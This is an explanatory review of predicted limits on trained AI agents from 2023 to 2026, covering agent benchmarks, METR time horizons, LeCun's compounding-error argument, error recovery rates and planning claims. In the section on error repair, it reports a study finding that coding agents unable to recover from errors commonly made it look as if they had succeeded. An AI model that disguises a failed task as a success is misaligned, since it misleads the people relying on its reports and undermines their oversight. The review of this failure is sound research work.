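# Predicted ceilings on trained AI agents and how they fared, 2023–2026

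## What was predicted and how a prediction can be scored

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. From 2023 onwards, developers increasingly used these models to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The model issues a command, reads the result, and repeats this until the task is done. During this period, some researchers and commentators gave specific reasons why models trained for this would stall on tasks that were long, took many steps or had no clear end. Some of the reasons were arithmetic, some came from complexity theory, and others concerned the cost of training. By December 2026 there were enough results to check most of them. Checking a prediction requires fixed definitions and a fixed standard for what would count against it, but the people who made the predictions often left both vague.

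### An agent fixes a bug

Django, a Python framework for building websites, once had a small bug that let usernames end with a line break. Two pieces of code checked usernames against a pattern ending in `$`, which in Python also matches just before a final line break. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces the fix, which replaces `$` with `\Z` so that the pattern matches only at the very end.

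An agent with this job starts from the bug report and a copy of the code. It might search for "UsernameValidator", open the file it finds, edit both patterns, write a short test with a bad username, run it, see Django reject the name, and stop. "Agent" here means a language model that repeatedly takes an action, sees the result and chooses the next action. This repair needs perhaps half a dozen steps. A long-horizon task needs many steps that depend on one another, or would take a skilled person hours or more.

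The model only produces text, so other software, called the scaffold, has to run the commands and return the output. A thin scaffold supplies a command line and little else. A heavy one might locate the faulty file with a hand-written search routine, ask the model for ten candidate repairs, run tests on each, discard the failures and keep a running summary of what has happened. Much of the knowledge about fixing bugs is then in code that people wrote.

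End-to-end training is meant to put that know-how into the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, by adjusting them on whole tasks. The main method is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times and training adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempts that earned more reward more likely. An episode is one complete attempt, from first action to reward. The base model is the model before any of this training, when it had only learned to predict text.

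An automatic check can supply the reward for fixing the Django bug, which makes it a verifiable reward. OpenAI describes two sets of tests that come with such a problem. The first set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct repair. The second set, the regression tests, passed before the repair and must still pass. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise, so it doesn't show which of the model's steps were good. Programming and mathematics have many problems that can be checked automatically with little effort, and Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* calls them natural targets for reinforcement learning for that reason.

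### Why limits looked plausible in 2023

Early scores were very low on tasks that people find easy. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are simple in concept but tedious in practice. One asks for the enrollment of a particular clinical trial on acne patients, as listed on a government website. People answered 92% of the questions correctly, taking roughly 6 to 17 minutes per question. GPT-4 with plugins answered 15% correctly, and none on the hardest level. The same model scored 86.4% on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge on which non-specialists score 34.5%. Missing knowledge was therefore not an obvious explanation, and the difficulty seemed to lie in carrying out several steps in a row.

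Agents have since closed much of that gap. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported a best score of 64.8% on GAIA's 165 public validation questions, achieved by Claude Opus 4. That comparison covers only two scaffolds and predates every 2026 model, so the score is better read as a minimum than as the current best.

For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a content management system, and set 812 tasks on them. In a typical task, the agent finds Pittsburgh's art museums on Wikipedia, plans a route between them on a map, and writes the route into a file in a code repository. The best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of the tasks, while people completed 78.24%. The team guessed that the models lacked the ability to explore actively and recover from failures.

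An agent has passed the human score on WebArena. *cotomi Act* (2026) reports 80.4% on the 179 tasks used for the human baseline, and 75.7% on the full set. Three annotators checked the automatic grades by hand for the smaller set, because the original grader had wrongly passed some attempts and wrongly failed others. Scores are lower on a harder successor, *WebArena-Pro* (2026), where the best agents reach 62.3% within 50 steps. Those agents ran inside the coding tools Codex and Claude Code. The best result in a generic scaffold, with different models, was 30.3%.

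SWE-bench has the most complicated history and is the most instructive about ceilings. *SWE-bench* (2023) collected 2,294 real issues like the Django bug from 12 Python projects, and the best model, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of them. There was no human score for comparison, though each issue came with a fix that a person had written. In 2024 OpenAI released a cleaned subset of 500 problems, SWE-bench Verified. By February 2026 the top score on it was 80.9%, and progress had slowed.

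Flawed test problems may help explain that slowdown, which looked like a limit on the models. OpenAI audited 138 problems that one of its models did not reliably solve and found material flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that demand a function name the task never mentions. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the whole set, so a solver without inside knowledge could hardly have scored much above 84%. Models also had inside knowledge. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the repair for the Django username problem when given only the problem's identification number. OpenAI dropped the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that scores on Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken too,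 and the company withdrew its recommendation. The rise in scores since Claude 2 is far too large for leaked answers alone to explain, but the final part of any of these curves is weak evidence of what the models can do.

None of this was visible in 2023, when the low scores fitted a widespread intuition. On 1 December, the programmer Simon Willison (2023) quoted Jeremy Howard, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, as saying that language models were missing a "planning piece". Howard said they failed terribly on fairly simple graph-coloring or stacking problems, which require trying things and backtracking, unless their training had included something similar. He presented it as close to a consensus that the language models of the day would not reach superintelligence.

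### What would refute a prediction

A low score measures how one model performed in one scaffold. A ceiling claim is the further prediction that more of the same training will not close the gap. Zhou and colleagues did not make that prediction, since they wrote about what "current" models lacked. Ceiling claims took three forms, and different evidence counts against each.

The boldest form of prediction is "never by this method". An example from bug fixing is that no amount of reinforcement learning will enable a language model to complete a repair of 500 dependent steps. One repeatable success would refute this, provided that the model was trained by reinforcement learning, the scaffold gave it little help and the tasks were new to it. Failures cannot fully confirm the prediction, since the next model may succeed. If a prediction rests on a mathematical proof, experiments cannot overturn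 the theorem, and the question is whether its assumptions describe the agents that people build.

"Not without an added component" is a more modest claim, and a harder one to test. One example is the claim that a model will repair bugs dependably only if a separate program checks each patch. Success with the checker is consistent with this claim, and only success without it would be a refutation. People can reasonably disagree about what counts as a component here. If a model succeeds because it learned in training to write and run its own tests, the claim is refuted, since nobody added the checking. If the scaffold forces a test run after every edit, success does not refute the claim, because the scaffold supplies the checking.

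Predictions that give a date are the easiest to score, as long as the forecaster said what would qualify. A prediction of "not before 2030" is wrong if even one qualifying result appears before 2030, and right otherwise. The meaning of a phrase like "reliable agents" can be disputed afterwards, so it is fairest to use the most natural reading at the time of writing.

Each claim then gets one of four verdicts. *Fell* means that later results contradict it. *Moved* means that the limit is real but lies much further out than the author predicted. For example, a model expected to break down after ten steps breaks down after a thousand. *Stands* means that results still agree with the claim, and *untested* means that no result bears on it yet. The verdict applies only to what the author claimed, so a prediction can fall even if the worry that prompted it was sound, or stand for reasons its author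 never gave.

### Training or scaffold?

Most of the predictions concern what training can do, while most published scores measure a model and its scaffold together. The scaffold in *cotomi Act*, for example, shows the model parts of a web page as they become relevant, compresses the session history into short descriptions of what changed, and bundles small actions into larger ones. With these techniques alone, it reached 76.5% on WebArena, just short of the human score. The full system, which also uses extra compute on each task as it runs, reached 80.4%. The higher figure refutes a claim that no agent will match people on WebArena, but not a claim that a trained model cannot keep track of a long session by itself, because hand-written code did much of the tracking.

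The number of points a scaffold adds varies, so its effect can't be removed by subtracting a fixed amount. On GAIA, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2% in one scaffold and 37.0% in another, though the higher score also came with a higher reasoning setting. GPT-4.1 scored 49.7% and 50.3% in the same two scaffolds. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers on agent failures and found that additional scaffolding did not consistently make agents more reliable. The scaffold used for a benchmark can also change while the benchmark's name stays the same. Epoch AI significantly upgraded its own scaffold in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

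A better test keeps the scaffold fixed and changes the model. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports WebArena results for four sizes of the Qwen3.5 model in the same browser interface, and success falls steadily from the largest to the smallest. This shows that the model matters, but because the models differ in size, it doesn't show what reinforcement learning contributed. Measuring that contribution requires testing the same base model before and after the training in the same scaffold, which comparisons of commercial models seldom allow. Many of the verdicts therefore rest on weaker evidence, mainly strong results in scaffolds too simple to account for them.

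### Measuring the length of a task

Several of the predictions are about task length, so a verdict of "moved" needs a unit. The best-known unit is the time horizon, which expresses a task's difficulty as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

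First, professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, make timed attempts at the tasks. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. The original set of 170 tasks starts at 3 seconds, for a question about which of four files is a shell script. Writing a script that converts data from one format to another, with the rules inferred from examples, takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading simulator with custom code for graphics chips takes 8 hours. For 21 tasks, the team had no human times and used its own estimates.

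Next, each model, inside a scaffold, attempts each task about eight times. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure, and where a task has a continuous score the researchers set a pass mark at human level. They then fit a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that here falls from near 1 to near 0, to the successes against the logarithm of human time:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the predicted chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, and β and h are fitted for each model. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which p is 50%, because the exponent is zero when t equals h. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the log-odds of success, ln(p / (1 − p)), as α − β log₂ t, which gives the same curve with a horizon of 2^(α/β).

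Take an invented model for which the fit gives α = 3.6 and β = 0.6. Then α/β = 6, and the horizon is 2⁶ = 64 minutes. The rest of the curve follows:

| Human time | log₂ of minutes | Log-odds | Predicted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 min | 2 | 2.4 | 92% |
| 16 min | 4 | 1.2 | 77% |
| 64 min | 6 | 0 | 50% |
| 256 min | 8 | −1.2 | 23% |

Each fourfold increase in task length lowers the model's log-odds of success by the same amount, so performance declines gradually, with no sudden cutoff. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is shorter, here about 13 minutes.

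On this measure, GPT-4 has a horizon of about 4 minutes, and o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025, has one of about 110 minutes. Horizons have kept growing since then, and so have disputes over what they measure.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can work unattended, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent also doesn't have an even chance of success on every task as long as its horizon. GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and has mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems in a row still count as a one-hour task. The people whose times were used to measure task length were also new to each task. When Kwa and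 colleagues compared groups on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the code's maintainers, so a two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a competent newcomer two hours.

In May 2026 METR added a notice that its task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI R&D were getting harder to measure. A horizon, like any other score, also measures a model together with its scaffold. METR picks the scaffold for each model after trials on a small development set, so a longer horizon does not by itself show how much training improved the model.

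### The claims

- Yann LeCun, 2023: small errors multiply, so a model that writes one word at a time goes wrong with near certainty on long outputs, and only a redesign can fix it.
- Jeremy Howard, 2023: language models lack the planning that problems with backtracking require.
- Jie Huang and colleagues, 2023: models cannot correct their own reasoning without outside feedback.
- Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues, 2024: models cannot plan or check plans by themselves and need an external verifier.
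- William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2023: a transformer, the usual design for language models, can solve only a restricted class of problems if it answers without intermediate steps.
- Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, 2025: the accuracy of reasoning models collapses once a puzzle passes a certain complexity.
- Yang Yue and colleagues, 2025: reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards makes a model likelier to find solutions that its base model could already reach, and adds no new ones.
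- Toby Ord, 2025: the longer the episode, the less a model learns from each unit of computing.
- Josh You, 2025: the fast growth of reasoning training will run into the limits of total computing power, possibly within a year, and then slow.
- Dwarkesh Patel, 2025: models that do not go on learning on the job cannot do most of what a long-term employee does.
- Andrej Karpathy, 2025: agents that work as dependably as an employee are about a decade away.
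- Jason Wei, 2025: how easily AI can learn a task depends on how easily someone can verify the result.

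## Small errors that multiply over many steps

The best-known case for a ceiling on language models is a single line of arithmetic. Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University who was then also Meta's chief AI scientist, presented it at a debate in March 2023, on a slide that called these models "doomed". A language model writes its answer one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and chooses each token in light of those before it. Models that work this way are *autoregressive*. LeCun let e stand for the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer n tokens long is correct only if all n tokens stay inside that set, so

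P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If e is 1 in 1,000, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer is correct about once in 22,000 attempts. LeCun granted that training can make e smaller. But it cannot make e zero, and for any e above zero, the probability of a correct answer approaches zero as the answer gets longer. He concluded that the problem would go away only if models stopped writing token by token. He repeated this at a seminar on 10 September 2025. The trade publication PPC Land reported that his slides gave the same formula, "assuming independence of errors", and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

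The formula assumes that a single wrong token ruins the whole answer, and in 2023 there was some reason to assume this. Language models learned from text that people had mostly corrected before publishing it. Chess books, for example, rarely show an author capturing a piece that isn't on the board and then correcting the mistake. A model that made such a mistake would therefore continue as if it were correct, and people who tried to play chess against ChatGPT early that year saw this happen.

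### From step accuracy to task length

An agent's work divides more naturally into steps than into tokens. Let p be the step accuracy, the probability that a model carries out one step correctly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used LeCun's assumptions to work out how long a task such a model can complete. The chance of getting H steps right in a row is p^H. Setting that equal to a required success rate s and taking logarithms gives H ln(p) = ln(s), so

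H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For a success rate of 50%, ln(s) is −0.693. The horizon, here counted in steps and not in human time, comes out as follows:

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Chance of 1,000 steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 69 | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 693 | 37% |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 90% |

LeCun used this arithmetic as grounds for pessimism, but it also implies that small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and p is close to 1, it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of about 0.69 / (1 − p) steps. Raising p from 99% to 99.9% makes that task ten times as long, but adds less than one point to the score on a test of single steps. Sinha and colleagues argue that progress on short questions can therefore appear to slow down while the length of task a model can finish keeps growing exponentially.

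Both readings depend on the assumptions that an error is equally likely at every step, whatever happened before, and that nothing ever repairs an error.

Repairing errors greatly lengthens the horizon, even in the simplest version of the calculation. If a model errs on 1% of its steps but catches and fixes 90% of those errors, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. In general, repairing a fraction r of errors multiplies the horizon by about 1 / (1 − r).

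Success still decays towards zero in that version, only more slowly. It need not do so if an agent can go back and fix a mistake at any later point. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026), a post from Stanford, describes this case as a chain with two states, on track and off track. At each step, an agent that is on track goes off with probability e, and one that is off track gets back on with probability q. Over a long run, the two switches happen equally often, so the agent is on track for a share q / (q + e) of the time. With e at 1% and q at 10%, that is 91%, however long the task.

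Miranda accepts LeCun's algebra but asks whether his model or the recoverable one better describes the systems people run, especially those in which a checker, such as a program that verifies proofs, can reject a bad step. If the recoverable model fits better, Miranda concludes, LeCun's argument misdescribes those systems even though its algebra is correct. The post reports no data on which model fits better. Most real work probably lies between the two, since an agent can rewrite a faulty function later but cannot unsend an email.

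The uniform error rate is open to doubt as well. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, point to measurements in which only about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context. They propose one error rate for the k tokens that matter and a much lower one for the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

If k grows more slowly than n, accuracy falls more slowly with length than LeCun's formula implies, and if k levels off, extra length barely reduces accuracy. Nobody has yet measured k and both error rates on a single benchmark, so this is a coherent alternative rather than a finding. The writer Gwern raised a simpler objection in 2023. A model that reasons in writing sometimes writes a wrong answer and then corrects it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer.

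### A running sum

Sinha and colleagues then measured how models perform over many steps. They supplied the plan and the knowledge each model needed, so that only execution could fail. The knowledge was a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. The plan was a sequence of these words, given one per turn. In each turn, the model looked up the word's number, added it to a running total and reported the new total.

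All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but the best open model in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns when it had to answer without writing out its working. By the horizon formula, a model that reaches 50% at 15 steps has a step accuracy of about 95.5%, well below the near-perfect accuracy on the first turn. The models could easily look up a number or add two numbers when each task was given separately. They did worse when they had to carry the total forward, and their accuracy on individual turns fell as the turns went by.

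The decline might have happened because longer text was harder to handle, whatever it contained, or because the models' earlier mistakes were causing new ones. To separate these explanations, the team replaced a model's past answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, from none to all, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

With a perfect history, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat below its starting level, so length alone did some harm. Larger models mostly overcame this, and those above 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. But the more errors the team put into the history, the worse the models did, and being larger didn't help. The paper calls this *self-conditioning*. A model that has learned to continue text plausibly tends to produce another wrong sum after a record full of them.

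LeCun's assumption that errors are independent was therefore wrong for these models, but they did even worse than they would have with a constant error rate.

The results were different for thinking models, which reinforcement learning has trained to write out long working before they answer. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have shifted the models from continuing the text towards getting the answer right. Or the models may approach each turn afresh because the software deletes their working from earlier turns. Their working never referred back to their earlier answers. Prompting ordinary models to reason step by step did not fix the problem, but removing old turns from the record helped, and a scaffold can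 do that.

The team also tested how many additions a model could carry out in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, managed at most six. Its thinking version, R1, managed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If the formula applied, GPT-5's result would imply about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps, and Claude's about one in 2,000. The test used no scaffold, so a scaffold can't explain these results. However, adding up a list is very different from running a software project, and a transformer could in principle learn to do much of the addition in parallel. The team also tested multiplication of small matrices, which is harder to do in parallel, and found a similar gap between thinking and direct answers.

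### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Later experiments have confirmed self-conditioning and shown that "thinking fixes it" was too strong a claim. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) tested more than 50 models on long answers in which a program could mark every item. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, later items were correct only about half the time. Hard problems could produce this pattern by causing errors throughout an answer, so the team also edited earlier items in a task where each item depends only on the question. The task was to replace every letter of a DNA sequence with its partner. Corrupting earlier letters made the next one more likely to be wrong, and correcting them helped, though by less. Length also lowered accuracy separately, but 95% of that drop came within roughly the first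 67 items. For answers of this kind, the accumulating harm comes mostly from past errors, not from length itself.

Error rates can also differ between parts of the same task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had the small model Qwen3-8B, without thinking, keep a ledger for 400 steps and scored each part of every entry. Over 8,000 steps the model never got the running count of entries wrong, but its error rate in spotting duplicate records rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second, so no single value of e describes the model. Serval then once added 10 to the count in the model's history, and in all 20 runs the model kept counting from the wrong number. When a reminder of the true count came before each new message, the model returned to the right number within two steps in all 20 runs.

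*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on thinking models. It tested 11 reasoning models by showing them one or two failed attempts at a problem and telling them to check each attempt before trying again. Accuracy typically dropped by 10 to 20 percentage points compared with a fresh start. On a set of competition problems, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 52% to 18% after seeing one failed attempt. Stronger models lost far less. GPT-5 fell from 89% to 88% on the same problems and from 91% to 85% on another set. Telling the models that the attempt was wrong did not remove the effect.

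Qwen3-32B with thinking was among the models whose performance fell, which seems to contradict the running-sum result. This is probably because the model could ignore its old answers in the running sum and start again from the words it had received, whereas Cheng and colleagues made it read the failed attempt. An agent on a real project is more often in the second situation, because it has to work with the code it wrote an hour ago. Training seems able to reduce some of this weakness. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that adding artificial errors to the context during reinforcement learning made models substantially more robust, though not immune.

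### How often agents repair their mistakes

If errors encourage further errors, agents can complete long tasks only if they repair a good share of them. Several teams have measured how often agents do this. *When to Intervene?* (2026) tracked 1,202 errors by agents operating a desktop computer and found that the agents recovered from 54.8% of them unaided. On web tasks, agents recovered from 32.8% of 201 errors. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web. On the tasks they shared, Claude Sonnet 4.5's recovery rate was 20.6 percentage points higher than that of the older Claude 3.7.

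*LH-Bench* (2026) examined 96 runs in which coding agents turned visual designs into working web pages. The agents made 590 errors and corrected 70.3% of them. They recovered more than 85% of the time after a precise error message from a compiler or similar tool, but only 17% of the time after an ambiguous sign of a configuration problem. As a rough conversion using the simple repair model, an 85% recovery rate would make the horizon nearly seven times as long, while a 17% rate would lengthen it by only a fifth. About seven in ten of the errors were failed tool calls, such as a request for a missing file, and an agent that recovers from those may still miss a subtle mistake in its reasoning. The next section covers the separate dispute over how well models find such mistakes without any outside signal.

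In some failed runs, the agent never fixes its error. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of command-line coding agents, found that most failed runs continued long after success had become impossible. Signs of the error were often available, and whether an agent recovered depended on whether it acted on them. Agents that could not recover commonly made it look as if they had succeeded.

A scaffold can also repair errors. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system handled each move separately, calling a language model several times and accepting an answer only after it had won enough votes. Without repair, even a 50% chance of that result would require an error rate below 7 in 10 million per move. The models still wrote token by token, so autoregressive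 generation does not rule out long error-free work. But few tasks divide so neatly into steps, and people designed both the division and the voting, so the result is weak evidence about what training alone can do.

### The half-life of an agent

Those studies count errors directly. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, approached the question from METR's data on how success falls with the time a task takes people. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, borrowed a concept from survival analysis, the *hazard rate*, which is the chance of failing in the next moment given no failure so far. The simplest assumption is that this rate is constant, as it is for a radioactive atom. An agent then has a half-life T, equal to its 50% time horizon, and completes a task of length t with probability

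P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

In Ord's model, doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The formula is the same as LeCun's, but it measures length in human minutes instead of tokens. Ord did not treat the half-life, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, as a ceiling, because it was doubling every seven months on METR's figures.

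Ord's curve fitted the data about as well as METR's own, though it has only one adjustable number per model and METR's has two. It also predicted that the 80% horizon would be about 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, close to the 0.25 measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though it had not been fitted to that ratio. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks in which failing any one means failing the whole task, and that the agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

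People did not fit the constant-hazard pattern. They succeeded on about half the tasks that took an hour and a half, and still succeeded on more than 20% at 12 hours. Ord gives the model's prediction for 12 hours as 6.25%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, so the prediction should be 0.4%, and the gap is much wider than the paper suggests. People might be better than agents at repairing their mistakes. The human data also mixed people of different ability, which can hide a constant hazard.

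In February 2026 Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate. A reanalysis of METR's data had used the Weibull curve, in which the hazard falls during a task if a number k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. For every model, k was below 1. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reported that k was about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people, and that it changed little as models improved. Progress had come from lowering the hazard throughout the task.

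There is also a reading with no hazard in it. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* proposes treating a task's length as a difficulty rating, like the rating of a chess opponent. An agent with horizon h then beats a task of length t with probability h / (h + t), and this explains the data about as well. The curves differ most on long tasks:

| Task length, in 50% horizons | Constant hazard | Weibull, k = 0.6 | Weibull, k = 0.37 | Difficulty rating |
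|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 35% | 41% | 33% |
| 4 | 6% | 20% | 31% | 20% |
| 8 | 0.4% | 9% | 22% | 11% |

A falling curve of this kind is weaker evidence about repair than it looks, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can also produce one. Suppose half of all tasks have a half-life of 8 hours for some agent and the other half have one of 30 minutes, with a constant hazard in each. Averaged over both kinds, 42% of attempts fail in the first hour, but only 23% of the survivors fail in the second. The rate falls because most attempts at the hard tasks have already failed, not because any attempt became safer as it went on. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025, and Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that curves like METR's can never rule it out.

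Zhao used repeated runs of the same task instead. If the hazard is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task of the same kind, because either way the agent must work for two hours without failing. If the hazard falls as the task goes on, the single long run is more likely to succeed, and if it rises, the two short runs are. In the main analyses, no model's 95% interval lay entirely within the range that indicates a falling hazard. When Zhao compared runs from different batches, the intervals for the five strongest models in METR's first data release, including o3 and GPT-5, lay entirely within the range that indicates a rising hazard.

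That would fit compounding errors, but the question is far from settled. In METR's second release, the same comparison was possible for five strong models, and three showed the same result. When Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed, none of ten models did. The test also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. If longer tasks are harder per minute, that would produce the same pattern.

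Long tasks are probably harder for reasons beyond their number of steps. METR deliberately avoids long tasks that are merely strings of short ones, which multiplying errors would describe best. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, which draws on its author's experience at METR, accepts that random slips are part of the explanation, and that self-conditioning and unfamiliar territory may be too. But longer tasks also tend to be less well defined and to require more judgment. They may need specialised know-how, although the author doubts that this explains much in METR's set. They also require an agent to budget its time and abandon a failing approach, which models often do badly. All of these difficulties may arise because models have practised on many more short tasks than long ones.

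GPT-5 always passed some tasks near its horizon and always failed others, which also suggests that tasks differ in kind. If every step carried an independent chance of failure, results on the same task would vary between runs much more often.

### Verdict

LeCun's algebra correctly shows that long outputs will almost certainly fail if errors are independent and can't be corrected. He predicted that this would happen to language models in practice and that only a major redesign could prevent it. That prediction failed. GPT-5, which writes one token at a time, carried out more than 2,000 additions in a single answer. A 16-hour task can take an agent tens of millions of tokens. If the agent couldn't correct its errors, it would need an error rate below 7 in 100 million to have an even chance of getting through 10 million tokens, and agents' measured error rates are far higher.

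The models did better than the formula predicted because they could repair their errors, which it assumed they could not. Errors were not independent either, but self-conditioning mostly makes matters worse, so it cannot explain the success. The training of thinking models is not naturally read as the major redesign that the prediction allowed for, since LeCun wanted models that no longer wrote token by token, and he repeated his conclusion five months after o3 came out. The formula remains a fair guide to errors that an agent cannot detect or undo. In *LH-Bench*, agents left 83% of their errors uncorrected after ambiguous feedback.

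## Planning and checking one's own work

An agent can repair a mistake only if something, often a compiler or a failing test, reveals it. In 2023 and 2024, two research groups argued that language models could not find their own errors without such outside help. One group, led by Subbarao Kambhampati at Arizona State University, also argued that language models could not plan.

### What a planning test measures

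In automated planning research, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. The field's standard toy problem is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time. In one example, block C sits on block A, block B is beside them on the table, and the goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. A six-step plan works: lift C off A, put C on the table, pick up B, stack it on C, pick up A, and stack it on B.

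Every action has preconditions and effects. For example, the hand can pick up a block only if the hand is empty and nothing sits on the block, and afterwards the hand is holding the block. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the final state satisfies the goal. A program can check this by stepping through the plan, and most studies use one called VAL.

Planning is hard because goals interfere with each other. In the example, stacking A on B as soon as A is free achieves half the goal, but the hand must then take A off again to move B. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) blamed some of the early enthusiasm about models' planning on a failure to notice this interference. A model trained on text about weddings can list what a wedding involves, and the list looks like a plan, but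 its problems appear when someone tries to carry it out.

A model's training data may also contain many Blocksworld solutions, so it could reproduce one without working out a plan. Mystery Blocksworld tests for this by giving the actions and objects unrelated names while keeping every precondition and effect. The six-step plan above stays valid under the new names. Renaming doesn't affect a conventional planning program, which uses only the preconditions and effects, but it removes the cues for a model that relies on remembered text about blocks.

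GPT-4 solved 210 of 600 ordinary problems with three to five blocks (35%), but only one of the 600 renamed versions. With a worked example in the prompt, it solved 206 ordinary problems and 26 renamed ones. Kambhampati and colleagues took this as evidence that models retrieve approximate plans from memory. The drop after renaming doesn't prove that, because people would also struggle to keep track of meaningless names. But *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) also reports a test in which GPT-4 was told how to translate the new names back into the old ones. A model that could translate and then plan should have scored close to 35%, but GPT-4 scored 10%.

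### A verifier outside the model

Kambhampati's group also argued on theoretical grounds that language models do not reason their way to answers, because they spend the same time on each token however hard the question is. If a model instead retrieves its answers, the difficulty of the task is irrelevant, so there is no reason to expect it to check solutions better than it finds them, even though checking is often easier.

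The group tested this on graph coloring, which means coloring the points of a network so that no two linked points match. GPT-4 was no better at checking colorings than at finding them. When it criticized its own answers and tried again, its results got worse, because it failed to recognize correct colorings it had found by luck.

The group's proposed remedy, LLM-Modulo, is a scaffold built around a sound verifier, meaning one that never accepts an invalid plan. The model proposes a plan, and if it fails the check, the verifier returns feedback ranging from "try again" to a list of every fault. The scaffold turns this feedback into a new prompt, and the loop continues until a plan passes or the attempts run out. Any plan it accepts is therefore valid according to the formal description of the problem. With VAL as the verifier, success on Blocksworld rose to 82% within 15 rounds. On the renamed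 version it reached only about 10%, because in most cases the model never proposed a valid plan.

The paper allowed that models might learn to criticize usefully if developers trained them on "corrections data" as well as correct data. A footnote added that a model could in principle learn to verify plans, as long as nobody required a guarantee.

### Asking a model to think again

*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) made a similar claim about everyday reasoning. It defined *intrinsic self-correction* as a model's attempt to fix its answer without outside feedback. Each model answered a question, reviewed its answer, and answered again without being told whether the first answer was right.

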